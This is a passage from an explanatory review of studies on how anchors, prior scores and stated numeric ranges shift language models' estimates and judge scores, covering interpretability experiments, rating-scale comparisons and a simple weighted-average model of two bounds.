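*The Long Road to the Same Answer* provides a closer comparison, using newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It compares each reasoning model with a related non-reasoning model, or with the same model with reasoning switched off. Across 30 decision scenarios covering six biases, the reasoning models were not less biased, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. But only five scenarios concerned anchoring, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens of reasoning on average even when allowed 8,192. Long reasoning could still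 help against anchors, but these results make it unsafe to assume that it does.

### Earlier scores in the prompt of an LLM judge

Companies often use a language model as a judge that scores the output of another model. If a text fails and comes back revised, its old score may still be in the judge's prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how this affects the new score. Eight judges rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4, in three conditions:

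- the task, the text and the scoring guide only
- the same prompt with a note that the text is a revision
- the same prompt with a block of metadata containing the revision note, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score.

The prior score was a random number from 0 to 3.99, so it was unrelated to the quality of the text. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran 192,000 evaluations, of which 185,271 produced a usable score. The table compares evaluations that included the full metadata block with evaluations that had no metadata.

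| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for seven of the eight judges. For the eighth, Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% interval runs from −0.054 to 0.038 and so includes zero.

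These figures measure the effect of the whole metadata block, not of the number alone. Comparing the block with the revision note doesn't isolate the prior score either, because the block also adds an attempt number and changes the layout. Kapetanovic and colleagues point this out and recommend a control with an irrelevant number in the same place. Every prior score was below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high prior score would raise the new one.

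Two smaller tests of GPT-4.1 suggest different effects of the number itself. On one piece of creative writing, the metadata block raised the probability that the score began with a 4 instead of a 5 from 7% to almost 100%, with practically no difference between prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9. If the judge had moved part of the way towards the number, the new score should have been lower after 1.0 than after 3.9. The judge seems to have responded more to being told that the text had failed before. On one summary, the new score rose by 0.27 for every extra point in the prior score, which is consistent with an anchoring index of 0.27.

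An earlier verdict can also influence a judge when it isn't a number. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort 219 messages into three categories, one of which was "compliant". Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the metadata listed a wrong category as the previous verdict. Part of the effect on scores may therefore be deference to an earlier judge, which an arbitrary maximum in a prompt would not necessarily trigger.

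### Measuring the contribution of the anchor

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, tried to measure how much the anchor contributes to the probability of each possible answer. Valencia-Clavijo tested six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, on questions modelled on the wheel experiment, such as the percentage of United Nations members that are Asian countries. The anchors were 10 and 65, or another pair 55 points apart. Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and averaged the percentages, weighted by probability, instead of sampling answers.

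The average was higher after the high anchor in 58 of 60 comparisons. Only the anchor changed between the two prompts in each comparison, so this is good evidence that the anchor caused the shift. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical shift was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original experiment on people, though the questions were different.

To find the anchor's contribution, Valencia-Clavijo divided each prompt into four parts: an opening sentence, a comparison, the question and the anchor. Leaving parts out in every possible way gives 16 prompts. The contribution of the anchor to one answer is

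β = (1/8) × Σ [v(S with anchor) − v(S)]

where S is one of the eight combinations of the other three parts, and v is the logarithm of the answer's probability. This is a Banzhaf value, a measure from game theory. An earlier version of the paper called it a Shapley value, a related measure that gives the combinations different weights.

The contributions were often inconsistent with the estimates. In GPT-Neo-125M, one of the smaller models, the high anchor raised the estimate in all ten comparisons, but the anchor's average contribution fell in eight, possibly because Valencia-Clavijo averages the contribution over all 101 answers. If a high anchor makes high answers more likely and low answers less likely, the two changes can cancel out in that average even though the estimate rises. Valencia-Clavijo also acknowledges that the method doesn't show how the model processes the anchor internally,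 because it works by removing parts of the prompt.

### Finding the anchor inside the model

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, about 30 in the smaller models that researchers usually study. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. Within a layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's state separately.

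Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, tested whether the anchor can be read from these hidden states. Shalankin printed a line such as "Rate this image as 8/10" on street photographs and asked six models that take both images and text to rate the visual appeal of each photograph from 0 to 10. All six models' ratings moved towards the printed number, and one model repeated the number every time it was 2, 4, 6 or 8. The line reads like an instruction, so some of this effect may come from following instructions rather than from anchoring. Shalankin also tested three models with other wordings, and a bare "8/10" had no significant effect on one of them.

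Shalankin then trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to identify the printed number from the hidden states. In all five models where this was possible, the probe was right at least 93% of the time by layer 12, and in one model by layer 4. The model's rating of the unmarked image was easiest to predict from deeper layers. The probe's accuracy shows that the number is present early on, but a model could represent a number accurately without using it.

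### Activation patching

Researchers have to change a hidden state to find out whether a model uses it. In activation patching, they run the model on two versions of a prompt, copy a hidden state from one run into the other and check whether the answer changes. For example, one prompt might say that a slot machine stopped on 79, and the other that it stopped on "XX". If copying the state for "79" at layer 5 into the second run raises the estimate, that state can carry the anchor's influence.

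Huang and colleagues used a version with three runs. In the clean run, the model reads the full question, including the anchor. In the corrupted run, random noise disturbs the tokens of interest, such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower" and the subject of the question. In the restored run, the noise remains but one hidden state gets its clean value back. The importance of that state is

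importance = D(clean, corrupted) − D(clean, restored)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the noise moves the model's next-token probabilities 0.8 away from the clean run and restoring one state reduces this to 0.3, the importance of the state is 0.5.

Huang and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, on ten questions where it had shown anchoring. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" were important only before the middle layers. The model's own reply to the comparison, "Higher" or "Lower", hardly mattered. They conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning it happens mainly in the early layers.

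The experiment shows that the answer depends on those tokens. It is weaker evidence about anchoring, because the importance score reflects any change in the probabilities, whether or not it is towards the anchor. "Shallow" may also be the wrong conclusion. If attention has already copied the information to later tokens by the middle layers, restoring the anchor's own hidden state after that point would do little, even if the number still influenced the answer.

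### Circuits for low and high anchors

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, measured movement towards the anchor directly. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, which included the true answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. In one of them, the true answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. The prompt begins with a sentence about a slot machine that stopped on one of the anchors. In the control prompt, a string of X's replaces the number. The measure is

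m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option)

where a logit is the raw score a model gives an option before it converts the scores into probabilities. If m falls, the anchor option has gained on the correct one. On average it fell for both low and high anchors in all four models tested, the 7B version of Qwen2.5 and the 8B version of Llama-3.1, each with and without the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

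Owusu and colleagues wanted to know which connections between the parts of a model carry this effect. There are too many to patch one by one, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the result from far fewer runs:

score ≈ (signal with anchor − signal without) × (change in m per unit of signal)

A connection gets a high score only if the anchor changes its signal and m is sensitive to that signal. The highest-scoring connections form a circuit. Because the scores are estimates, Owusu and colleagues then tested each circuit with real patching. They kept the circuit's signals from the control prompt and replaced all others with those from the anchored prompt. If m stays close to its control value, the circuit accounts for most of the anchor's effect on m.

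In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the effect of low anchors and nearly all of the effect of high ones. Random sets of the same size recovered almost nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 5% recovered only 41% of the effect of low anchors, so the effect is not always this concentrated.

Within each model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their connections, and a circuit found with one type of anchor recovered on average 72% to 99% of the effect of the other. Circuits transferred less well between the two versions of a model. For low anchors in Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own circuit recovered 92% of the effect, while the circuit from its instruction-trained version recovered 29%. Circuits for high anchors generally transferred better.

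The important connections in the circuits started mostly in the early layers of the Llama models, but mostly in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. Huang and colleagues tested only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their finding of a shallow effect may be specific to Llama.

This is the best evidence so far about the internal causes of anchoring, but the models chose between options instead of writing a number freely. The anchor was always one of the options, so a model might favour it just because it had already appeared in the prompt. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tended to move away from the anchor when there were only two options. Also, m is not always a good measure of the shift in the estimate. The correlation between m and the shift was only 0.18 for high anchors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

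None of these experiments on models' answers or circuits tested a minimum and a maximum together. Shaki and colleagues gave GPT-3 two numbers in some prompts, but both were small or both were large. The circuits for low and high anchors overlap, so the two numbers in "Answer between 0 and 500" could plausibly act through many of the same connections. If they do, their effects might not simply add up. The overlap doesn't show which number would have more influence. Researchers could test this with the same method, by replacing the 0, the 500 or both with X's and then patching each number's signals back in separately.

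## What happens to a model's answer when the prompt states a minimum and a maximum?

The most direct test would ask a model to estimate the same quantity, such as hours, dollars or calories, with and without a stated range. Nobody seems to have published such a test, although one could easily have gone unnoticed in a paper on another subject. Most experiments that vary a range are about rating scales.

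*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studies Fermi estimation, which means working out a rough answer from a few known facts. One of its prompts tells the model to bracket a quantity between two bounds and report their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For bounds of 20 and 500 hours, this is √(20 × 500) = 100 hours, well below the ordinary midpoint of 260. This is similar to giving the model a range, except that the model chooses the bounds itself from what it knows. The prompt also asks for the final answer before the bounds, so unless the model reasons beforehand, the bounds it writes down can't influence its estimate.

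### Picking a number when there is nothing to estimate

A range may favour some numbers before the model has considered any facts. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined which whole number models are most likely to pick from a range. These are the leading picks of models trained to follow instructions:

| Top of the range | Most common pick | Pick divided by the top |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
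| 20 | 14 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 17 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 42 | 0.42 |

The models agreed surprisingly often. For the shortest range, 3 was the most common pick in 30 of the 33 combinations of model and test condition. For the range up to 10, 7 was the most common pick in 28 of the 33. The picks rose with the maximum, but the pick as a fraction of the maximum varied, and it did not steadily rise or fall as the range grew.

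Models also keep returning to the same few numbers. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, did this even when it picked a number from 1 to 100 a thousand times. Models can also answer outside the stated range. In the same study, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 once answered 12 for a range of 1 to 10, and once answered 9 for a range of 1 to 5.

If a model knows almost nothing about a project, its estimate might move towards such a favourite number. This is speculation, since picking a number and estimating a quantity are different tasks, but it suggests that an uninformed answer wouldn't necessarily be close to the midpoint.

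### The same answers graded on thirteen scales

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, grade answers that it had written itself. The answers were to problems in maths, science and coding, and to more open-ended requests. The grading prompt asked for one number between a minimum and a maximum, and Kim and colleagues changed only those two numbers. They then converted every score to a common scale:

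normalised score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) × 100

Normalising the scores to a scale from 0 to 100 turns both a 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 and an 800 on a scale from 0 to 1,000 into 80. If the range had no effect on the verdict, the normalised score would be the same for every range. The table gives the means for ten of the thirteen ranges and four of the eight sets of tasks.

| Range | MATH-500 (maths) | Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | IFEval (following instructions) | WritingBench (writing) |
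|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 89.9 |
| 0 to 1 | 85.7 | 94.9 | 80.2 | 86.0 |
| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 84.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 93.3 | 82.5 | 85.9 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 87.4 | 93.9 | 80.8 | 86.3 |
| 3 to 15 | 85.8 | 94.3 | 81.4 | 85.6 |
| −5 to 5 | 87.2 | 97.6 | 82.0 | 91.4 |
| −5 to 2 | 88.2 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 85.4 | 89.9 | 77.6 | 79.9 |

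Raising the maximum from 5 to 1,000 did not produce more generous scores. The normalized mean fell from 97.4 to 93.9 for Arena-Hard and rose by less than a point for MATH-500. The raw Arena-Hard mean went from about 4.9 to about 939, roughly as expected from the change of scale. The two narrow decimal ranges lowered scores the most, especially on tasks without a single correct answer.

Individual gradings changed more than the averages. Across the twelve other ranges, 14.2% of gradings differed from the corresponding grading on the 0 to 5 scale by more than 10 normalised points, and 5.7% by more than 20. Rounding may explain some of these differences, because one whole step on the 0 to 5 scale is 20 normalised points. Ordinary variation between runs may also contribute. Kim and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens, to 0, but a model's answers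 can still vary at that setting.

Differences of more than 10 points were more common on tasks that call for judgement (19.9%) than on tasks with checkable answers (11.8%). The ranking of the graded models was much more stable than their scores. Kim and colleagues graded answers from eight models to MATH-500 and Arena-Hard on six of the scales, and each benchmark's ranking was the same on every scale. This was true even though the average Arena-Hard score was 9.8 points lower on the 0.74 to 1.48 scale than on the 0 to 5 scale.

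### How a 7.0 became 80 out of 100

In a separate test of where the ends of a range fall, the largest change came from the range 6.2 to 7.2. On the scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini had given the maximum in 78.9% of 2,284 gradings. On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave in 58.5% of gradings, although the maximum was 7.2. The normalised score is

(7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) × 100 = 0.8 / 1.0 × 100 = 80

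Many answers that had received full marks on the ordinary scale therefore dropped to 80. The result was similar on the range from 3.7 to 4.7, where the most common score was 4.6, or 90 after normalisation.

The width of the range doesn't explain this. Kim and colleagues compared each range with the scale from 0 to 100 and found differences of more than 10 points in 81.5% of gradings for 6.2 to 7.2, but in only 16.0% for 6 to 7, which is equally wide. The obvious explanation is that the model tends to answer 7.0 because it is a round number, even when the scale goes slightly higher.

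That explanation is incomplete, because 4.6 is no rounder than 4.7. The model also chose maximums that weren't round numbers. Its most common score was 4.07 on the range from 3.33 to 4.07, rather than the nearby 4.0, and 15.74 on the range from 0.74 to 15.74. Kim and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear.

Normalisation also makes the effect look larger. Stopping 0.2 below the maximum lowers the normalised answer by 20 points when the range is 1 wide, by 4 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Before normalisation, 7.0 is less than 3% below 7.2.

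### Two changes to the prompt

Kim and colleagues tried two fixes. The "Allowed List" prompt lists every permitted score (for example, 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2) and tells the judge to choose one. The "Explicit Max" prompt tells the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and values in between to partially correct ones. The table shows how often the normalised score for the range from 6.2 to 7.2 differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0 to 5 scale.

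| Tasks | Range only | Allowed List | Explicit Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

Explicit Max worked better on all six. It almost eliminated the problem in maths, where a judge can tell whether an answer is fully correct. It helped much less on Arena-Hard, where it is harder to say what a perfect answer would be. The Allowed List, which only showed the judge that 7.2 was available, had little effect there. The judge gave the maximum in 3.0% of Arena-Hard gradings with the Allowed List, compared with 24.2% with Explicit Max.

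This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the range, because Explicit Max also changed the grading instructions. The gradings on the 0 to 5 scale used the original prompt, and the new instructions might have changed those scores too, had they been used there.

### Other judges and other languages

The results for 6.2 to 7.2 come from GPT-5-mini alone. Kim and colleagues also compared seventeen judges, but only on the scales 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48, and only for answers to GPQA and AIME. The share of scores that differed by more than 10 points ranged from 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. It was 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 22.7% for GPT-5-mini.

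More capable judges were generally less sensitive to the change, but size alone did not reliably predict sensitivity. The share was 94.0% for the large Llama-3.1-70B, and in the Qwen3 family the 8B model (15.7%) was less sensitive than the 32B model (21.0%).

The language of the prompt also affected the grades. When GPT-5-mini graded the same kind of English answers on a scale of 0.74 to 1.48, it gave the maximum in 33.9% of gradings with an English prompt, 21.9% with a Korean one, 14.3% with a Chinese one and 38.7% with a Japanese one. The range was the same each time, so its effect also depends on the text around it.

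### Confidence scales with unusual ends

Programs often prompt a model to rate its confidence in an answer, usually from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested other scales on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered questions on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions, then gave their confidence as a whole number. The prompt always explained both ends of the scale. On a scale from 14 to 86, for example, 14 meant no confidence and 86 meant absolute certainty.

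Even on the ordinary scale, the models used few of the available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 in 68.4% of cases, while the most common answer was 95 for GPT-5.2 and 90 for the two Llama 4 models. For each model, the three most common numbers made up at least 78% of the answers.

About a fifth of the whole numbers in each range below are multiples of five, but the models chose them far more often. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the six models.

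| Range | Answers that were multiples of five | Answers clearly outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 88.7–96.5% | 0% |
| 0 to 97 | 85.3–93.8% | 0.4–1.2% |
| 0 to 73 | 71.2–82.6% | 1.8–5.8% |
| 7 to 79 | 69.8–81.2% | 2.1–6.1% |
| 14 to 86 | 68.5–80.1% | 2.4–6.5% |
| 3 to 38 | 58.3–68.4% | 8.6–21.2% |

Gemini adapted only partly when the scale changed. It gave the maximum in 68.4% of cases on the ordinary scale, so if it had adapted fully to a scale from 0 to 73, it would have answered 73 about as often. Since 73 isn't a multiple of five, at most about 32% of its answers could then have been multiples of five. The actual figure was 82.4%, so many of its answers must have been a nearby round number such as 70, much like the 7.0 on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2.

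Dai and Wang counted an answer as outside the range only if it missed by more than 5% of the range's width, so an answer of 100 counted as valid on the scale from 0 to 97. On the scale from 3 to 38, an answer of 40 or more was a violation. GPT-5.2 had the fewest violations on that scale (8.6%) and Qwen3-30B had the most (21.2%). Some models may have kept to the familiar scale and answered 90 or 95, but this can't be confirmed from the violation rate alone.

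In another test, Dai and Wang kept the maximum at 100 and raised the minimum from 0 to 20, 40 and 60. They measured what share of the range the middle 90% of each model's answers covered. For GPT-5.2, it was 12.4% of the range from 0 to 100, or about 12 points. If the model had only rescaled its answers to the range from 60 to 100, they would still have covered 12.4% of it, or about 5 points. They covered 7.2%, or about 3 points. The answers bunched near the maximum more than rescaling alone would have caused.

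Dai and Wang suggest that models favour round numbers because these are common in training text. They also examined next-token probabilities in two open models. With the scale from 0 to 100, over 92% of the probability they counted was on multiples of five, so the preference was present before the model chose a token. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show where the preference came from.

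Every model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 with the 0 to 20 scale, 0.92 with 0 to 100 and 0.72 with 3 to 38, on a measure where 1 means that no available information is lost.

### Format, length and sign

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested more recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Five models rated the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments. The 16 scales combined three features:

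- format, with either whole numbers only or any number in the range
- length, with 3, 5, 11 or 21 points
- sign, with either a range centred on 0, such as −5 to 5, or one without negative numbers, such as 0 to 10.

Jo and colleagues converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1 and compared scales that differed in only one feature. The average score moved by 0.098 when they changed the format or the length and by 0.085 when they changed the sign. When they divided the scores into low, middle and high thirds, each type of change moved between 18% and 20% of the texts into a different third.

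These figures are averages of the size of each shift, ignoring direction. If one text's score rises by 0.1 and another's falls by 0.1, the average shift is 0.1, although the mean score is unchanged. These models also ran with some randomness, and variation between runs adds to the figure. An average shift of about 0.10 is therefore not evidence that a longer scale raises scores.

Rounding explains part of the effect of format. A 3-point scale has only the values 0, 0.5 and 1 after conversion, so rounding evenly spread scores to the nearest value would move them by 0.125 on average, and the observed shift was 0.146. On 21-point scales, rounding should move scores by only about 0.013, but they moved by 0.078. When models could use any number in the range, changing the length still moved scores by 0.068, so rounding can't be the whole reason for that shift either.

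The clearest shift in a known direction was for toxicity. The models put substantially more comments in the high third when the scale included negative numbers. Jo and colleagues think that they treated 0 as "not toxic" on these scales. A harmless comment scored 0 then lands in the middle of a scale from −5 to 5, and a mildly toxic one scored 2 becomes

(2 − (−5)) / (5 − (−5)) = 0.7

which is in the high third. The same 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 would be 0.2. People also choose the lower half of a scale less often when it runs from −5 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, as earlier survey research that Jo and colleagues cite found.

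This upward shift came from a lower minimum, which changed what 0 meant, rather than from a higher maximum. Detailed grading criteria did not help, as they changed the average sensitivity to each feature by at most 0.007.

### Comparing 0 to 5 with 0 to 10

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models rate 150 items on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher. They also measured the average gap between the models' and students' mean scores, as a share of the scale's range.

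| Scale | Agreement between models and people | Average gap | Reliability of the people | Reliability of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models and people agree best on a scale from 0 to 5. However, both groups changed scales, so either could have caused the dip at 0 to 10. On that scale, agreement was lowest among the people and highest among the models. The best scale also varied by task. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, models and people agreed most on the scale from 0 to 10.

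Comparing each model with itself across the three scales shows more about the effect of a range. A model's scores for moral questions were almost interchangeable, with an average agreement of 0.958. For MT-Bench the average was 0.740, and for the small model Mistral-7B it was only 0.479. As in the results from Kim and colleagues, the scale mattered more when the verdict was less clear-cut. But low agreement doesn't show whether scores went up or down.

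### Answers that were too low

A maximum of 100 doesn't always pull a model's answers up. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-14B's answers were too low for two survey questions with a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the model information about real people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, and had it predict each person's answers. One question asked for the chances of living to a certain age, and the other for the chances of working full-time after 63.

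The model either gave any number from 0 to 100 or chose from a list of the multiples of 10 in that range. In both formats, its mean prediction was below the mean of the real answers. The list also made its predictions cluster around a few values.

The evidence is weaker for the question about life expectancy, because Garzón and colleagues contradict themselves by reporting elsewhere in the paper that the model overestimated people's answers to it. The result for working after 63 has no such conflict. Neither question had a version without a range, so the range may have raised the model's estimates, lowered them or had no effect.

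Garzón and colleagues also conclude that the model avoids extreme answers. When the model had only seven basic facts about each person, its answers about working after 63 were concentrated in the middle, while real people mostly gave very low or very high ones. The researchers also grouped people by the model's prediction and calculated the mean of each group's real answers. People with low predictions had a higher mean than people whose real answers were low, and the reverse was true at the high end. This is weaker evidence because any imperfect prediction would produce the same pattern, since some people with low predictions will have given middle or high answers.

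### Scores that stayed near the centre

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found a similar pattern in a medical task, the clock-drawing test. A patient draws a clock that shows a given time, and a low score can indicate cognitive impairment. Zhang and colleagues had several models, including GPT-5, score 597 drawings from 0 to 5, with about 100 drawings for each score from human raters.

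GPT-5 gave a score of 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a true score of 0. It gave a score of 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings with a true score of 5, and a score of 5 to only 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same tendency more strongly.

Some errors towards the centre are unavoidable, since a drawing that deserves a 5 can only be wrongly scored too low. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model they had trained on clock drawings. GPT-5 made errors towards the centre on 34.0% of the drawings, and the trained model on 25.6%. The difference is significant, but much smaller than one would expect from the figures for GPT-5 alone.

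GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the 100 drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 of the 100 that deserved a 4. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can give extreme scores but avoids them. It also seems to have had trouble telling a 4 from a 5. Both could be true, because it gave a 5 to only 48 drawings when 100 deserved one.

Changes to the prompt had mixed results. Showing GPT-5 five example drawings for each score raised its accuracy on true 5s from 22% to 52%, but on true 0s only from 35% to 41%. Removing all medical language, which might have been making the model cautious, reduced its accuracy on true 5s to 5%.

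GPT-5-mini gave full marks in most of the gradings by Kim and colleagues, so language models don't generally avoid the ends of a scale. Most of the answers in those gradings were good, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose equal numbers of good and bad drawings. Zhang and colleagues also never changed the scale, so their results show a tendency towards the centre but not that the numbers 0 and 5 caused it.

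### Which of the four outcomes occurred?

A stated range can move a model's answer to the midpoint, towards one bound or all the way to that bound, or it can leave the answer unchanged. Telling which happened requires a baseline estimate made without the range, and none of the rating experiments had one. The closest substitute is the same judgement made on another scale, and the answer counts as unchanged if its normalised score is the same on both.

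| Experiment | Closest outcome | Why it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, scales from 0 to 5 up to 0 to 1,000 | Little change on average | Individual scores moved in both directions |
| Kim and colleagues, 6.2 to 7.2 | A stop just below the maximum | Only one model, and some other odd maximums had no such effect |
| Dai and Wang, minimum raised to 60 | Answers closer to the maximum | Models already gave high answers on the ordinary scale |
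| Jo and colleagues, scales with negative numbers | More high scores for toxicity | The new minimum changed the meaning of 0 |
| Li and colleagues | Cannot be classified | They measured agreement, not direction |
| Garzón and colleagues | Answers below the human mean | No version without a range, and contradictory results |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers towards the centre | The range never changed |

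Two results do not fit any of the four, and neither involves the range itself pulling the answer. Models sometimes answered outside the range, and they often gave a familiar number instead of the one that fit the scale.

### Why hours are different from scores

On a rating scale, the maximum stands for the best possible answer or complete certainty, so a model has a good reason to use it often. Explicit Max works by making that reason clear. A 500-hour maximum for a project's length has no such meaning, so a model has no similar reason to answer 500 when the project would take 40 hours.

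The measure of error is different too. An answer of 7.0 instead of 7.2 loses 20 points out of 100 on the narrow grading scale, but for a task that takes 7.2 hours it would be off by 12 minutes. A preference for round numbers probably affects estimates of hours as well, for example by turning 38 into 40, but usually with little harm.

Most of the rating experiments also tested answers near the top of the range, whereas an estimate of 40 hours in a range from 0 to 500 is near the bottom. GPT-5-mini gave high scores because most of the answers it graded were good, and models usually reported high confidence. The maximum could raise an estimate of 40 hours by a large amount, but it could hardly raise a score of 97 out of 100.

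The most important difference is that a new maximum changes the unit of a score but not the unit of an estimate in hours. When Kim and colleagues raised the maximum score from 5 to 1,000, the raw scores rightly became almost 200 times as large. If a model treated hours the same way and placed a small project 8% of the way up the range, it would answer 40 hours when the maximum was 500 and 80 hours when it was 1,000. A model that treated hours as a fixed unit would answer 40 hours both times. The rating experiments can't distinguish these two models, because both would give higher scores on a larger scale.

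## When would two bounds push an estimate up and not towards the middle?

For the 40-hour project with "Answer between 0 and 500", a pull towards the middle of the range, 250, also raises the estimate. The maximum must have more influence than the minimum for an estimate to rise past the middle, or to rise further when it already starts above the middle.

### A formula with two pulls

Choplin and Tawney (2010), in *Mathematically Modeling Anchoring Effects*, treat an anchored estimate as a weighted average:

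estimate = wA + (1 − w)U

Here A is the anchor, U is what the person would have said without it, and w is the weight of the anchor. The researchers tested this by asking 160 train passengers in Chicago about the height of the Sears Tower. The passengers all first marked the height on a drawing, which recorded their belief without a number. Half of them then said whether the tower was more or less than 1,367 feet tall, and everyone gave an estimate in feet. The researchers used the answers from passengers who saw no anchor to convert the marks to feet. The best-fitting w was 0.47, so the anchored estimates moved almost halfway to the anchor.

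The same idea extends to a stated range. The following version is only an illustration, not a formula fitted to the answers of language models:

estimate = b + w₁(L − b) + w₂(H − b)

The baseline estimate is b, and the bounds are L and H. The pulls, w₁ and w₂, are the shares of the distance to each bound that the estimate moves. The minimum lowers the estimate by w₁(b − L) and the maximum raises it by w₂(H − b), so the shift is upward when

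w₂(H − b) > w₁(b − L)

If the pulls are equal, they cancel, and the condition becomes H − b > b − L. This holds whenever b is below the midpoint. With pulls of 0.1 and a range from 0 to 500, a baseline of 40 gives

40 − 4 + 46 = 82

and a baseline of 450 gives

450 − 45 + 5 = 410

One can also rewrite the formula as a single pull of strength w₁ + w₂ towards a target T:

T = (w₁L + w₂H) / (w₁ + w₂)

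If the two bounds pull equally on the estimate, T is their midpoint, 250. The rise from 40 to 82 and the fall from 450 to 410 are then the same effect, because each estimate moves one fifth of the way to 250.

Language models' estimates do sometimes lean towards the middle of a range. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) had nine models estimate positions, lengths, distances and the durations of conversations. When Llama-4 Maverick estimated the ratio between two lines, its answers leaned towards the centre of the range of ratios in the experiment. A weighted average of the true value and a fixed prior belief described these answers well. In this account, the weight of the prior depends on how precise it is relative to the information about the case at hand. If that information is four times as precise, the prior gets a weight of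 one fifth. For a 40-hour project and a prior of 250 hours, the estimate is again 82 hours.

The models in these experiments could learn the range from earlier trials, which stayed in the prompt. One manipulation came closer to a stated range by adding to the instructions either text or numbers that fitted the range or a request to consider noise in the model's measurements. But the score that Ma and colleagues built from this and other manipulations measures only whether the weight of the prior belief rose, so it doesn't show how far a stated range moves an estimate.

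### Why the baseline is usually below the middle

People often write ranges that start at 0, because hours, dollars and counts can't be negative. The maximum has to leave room for the largest case, so if a company uses one prompt for all its projects and one of them takes 450 hours, the prompt needs a maximum near 500 for every project.

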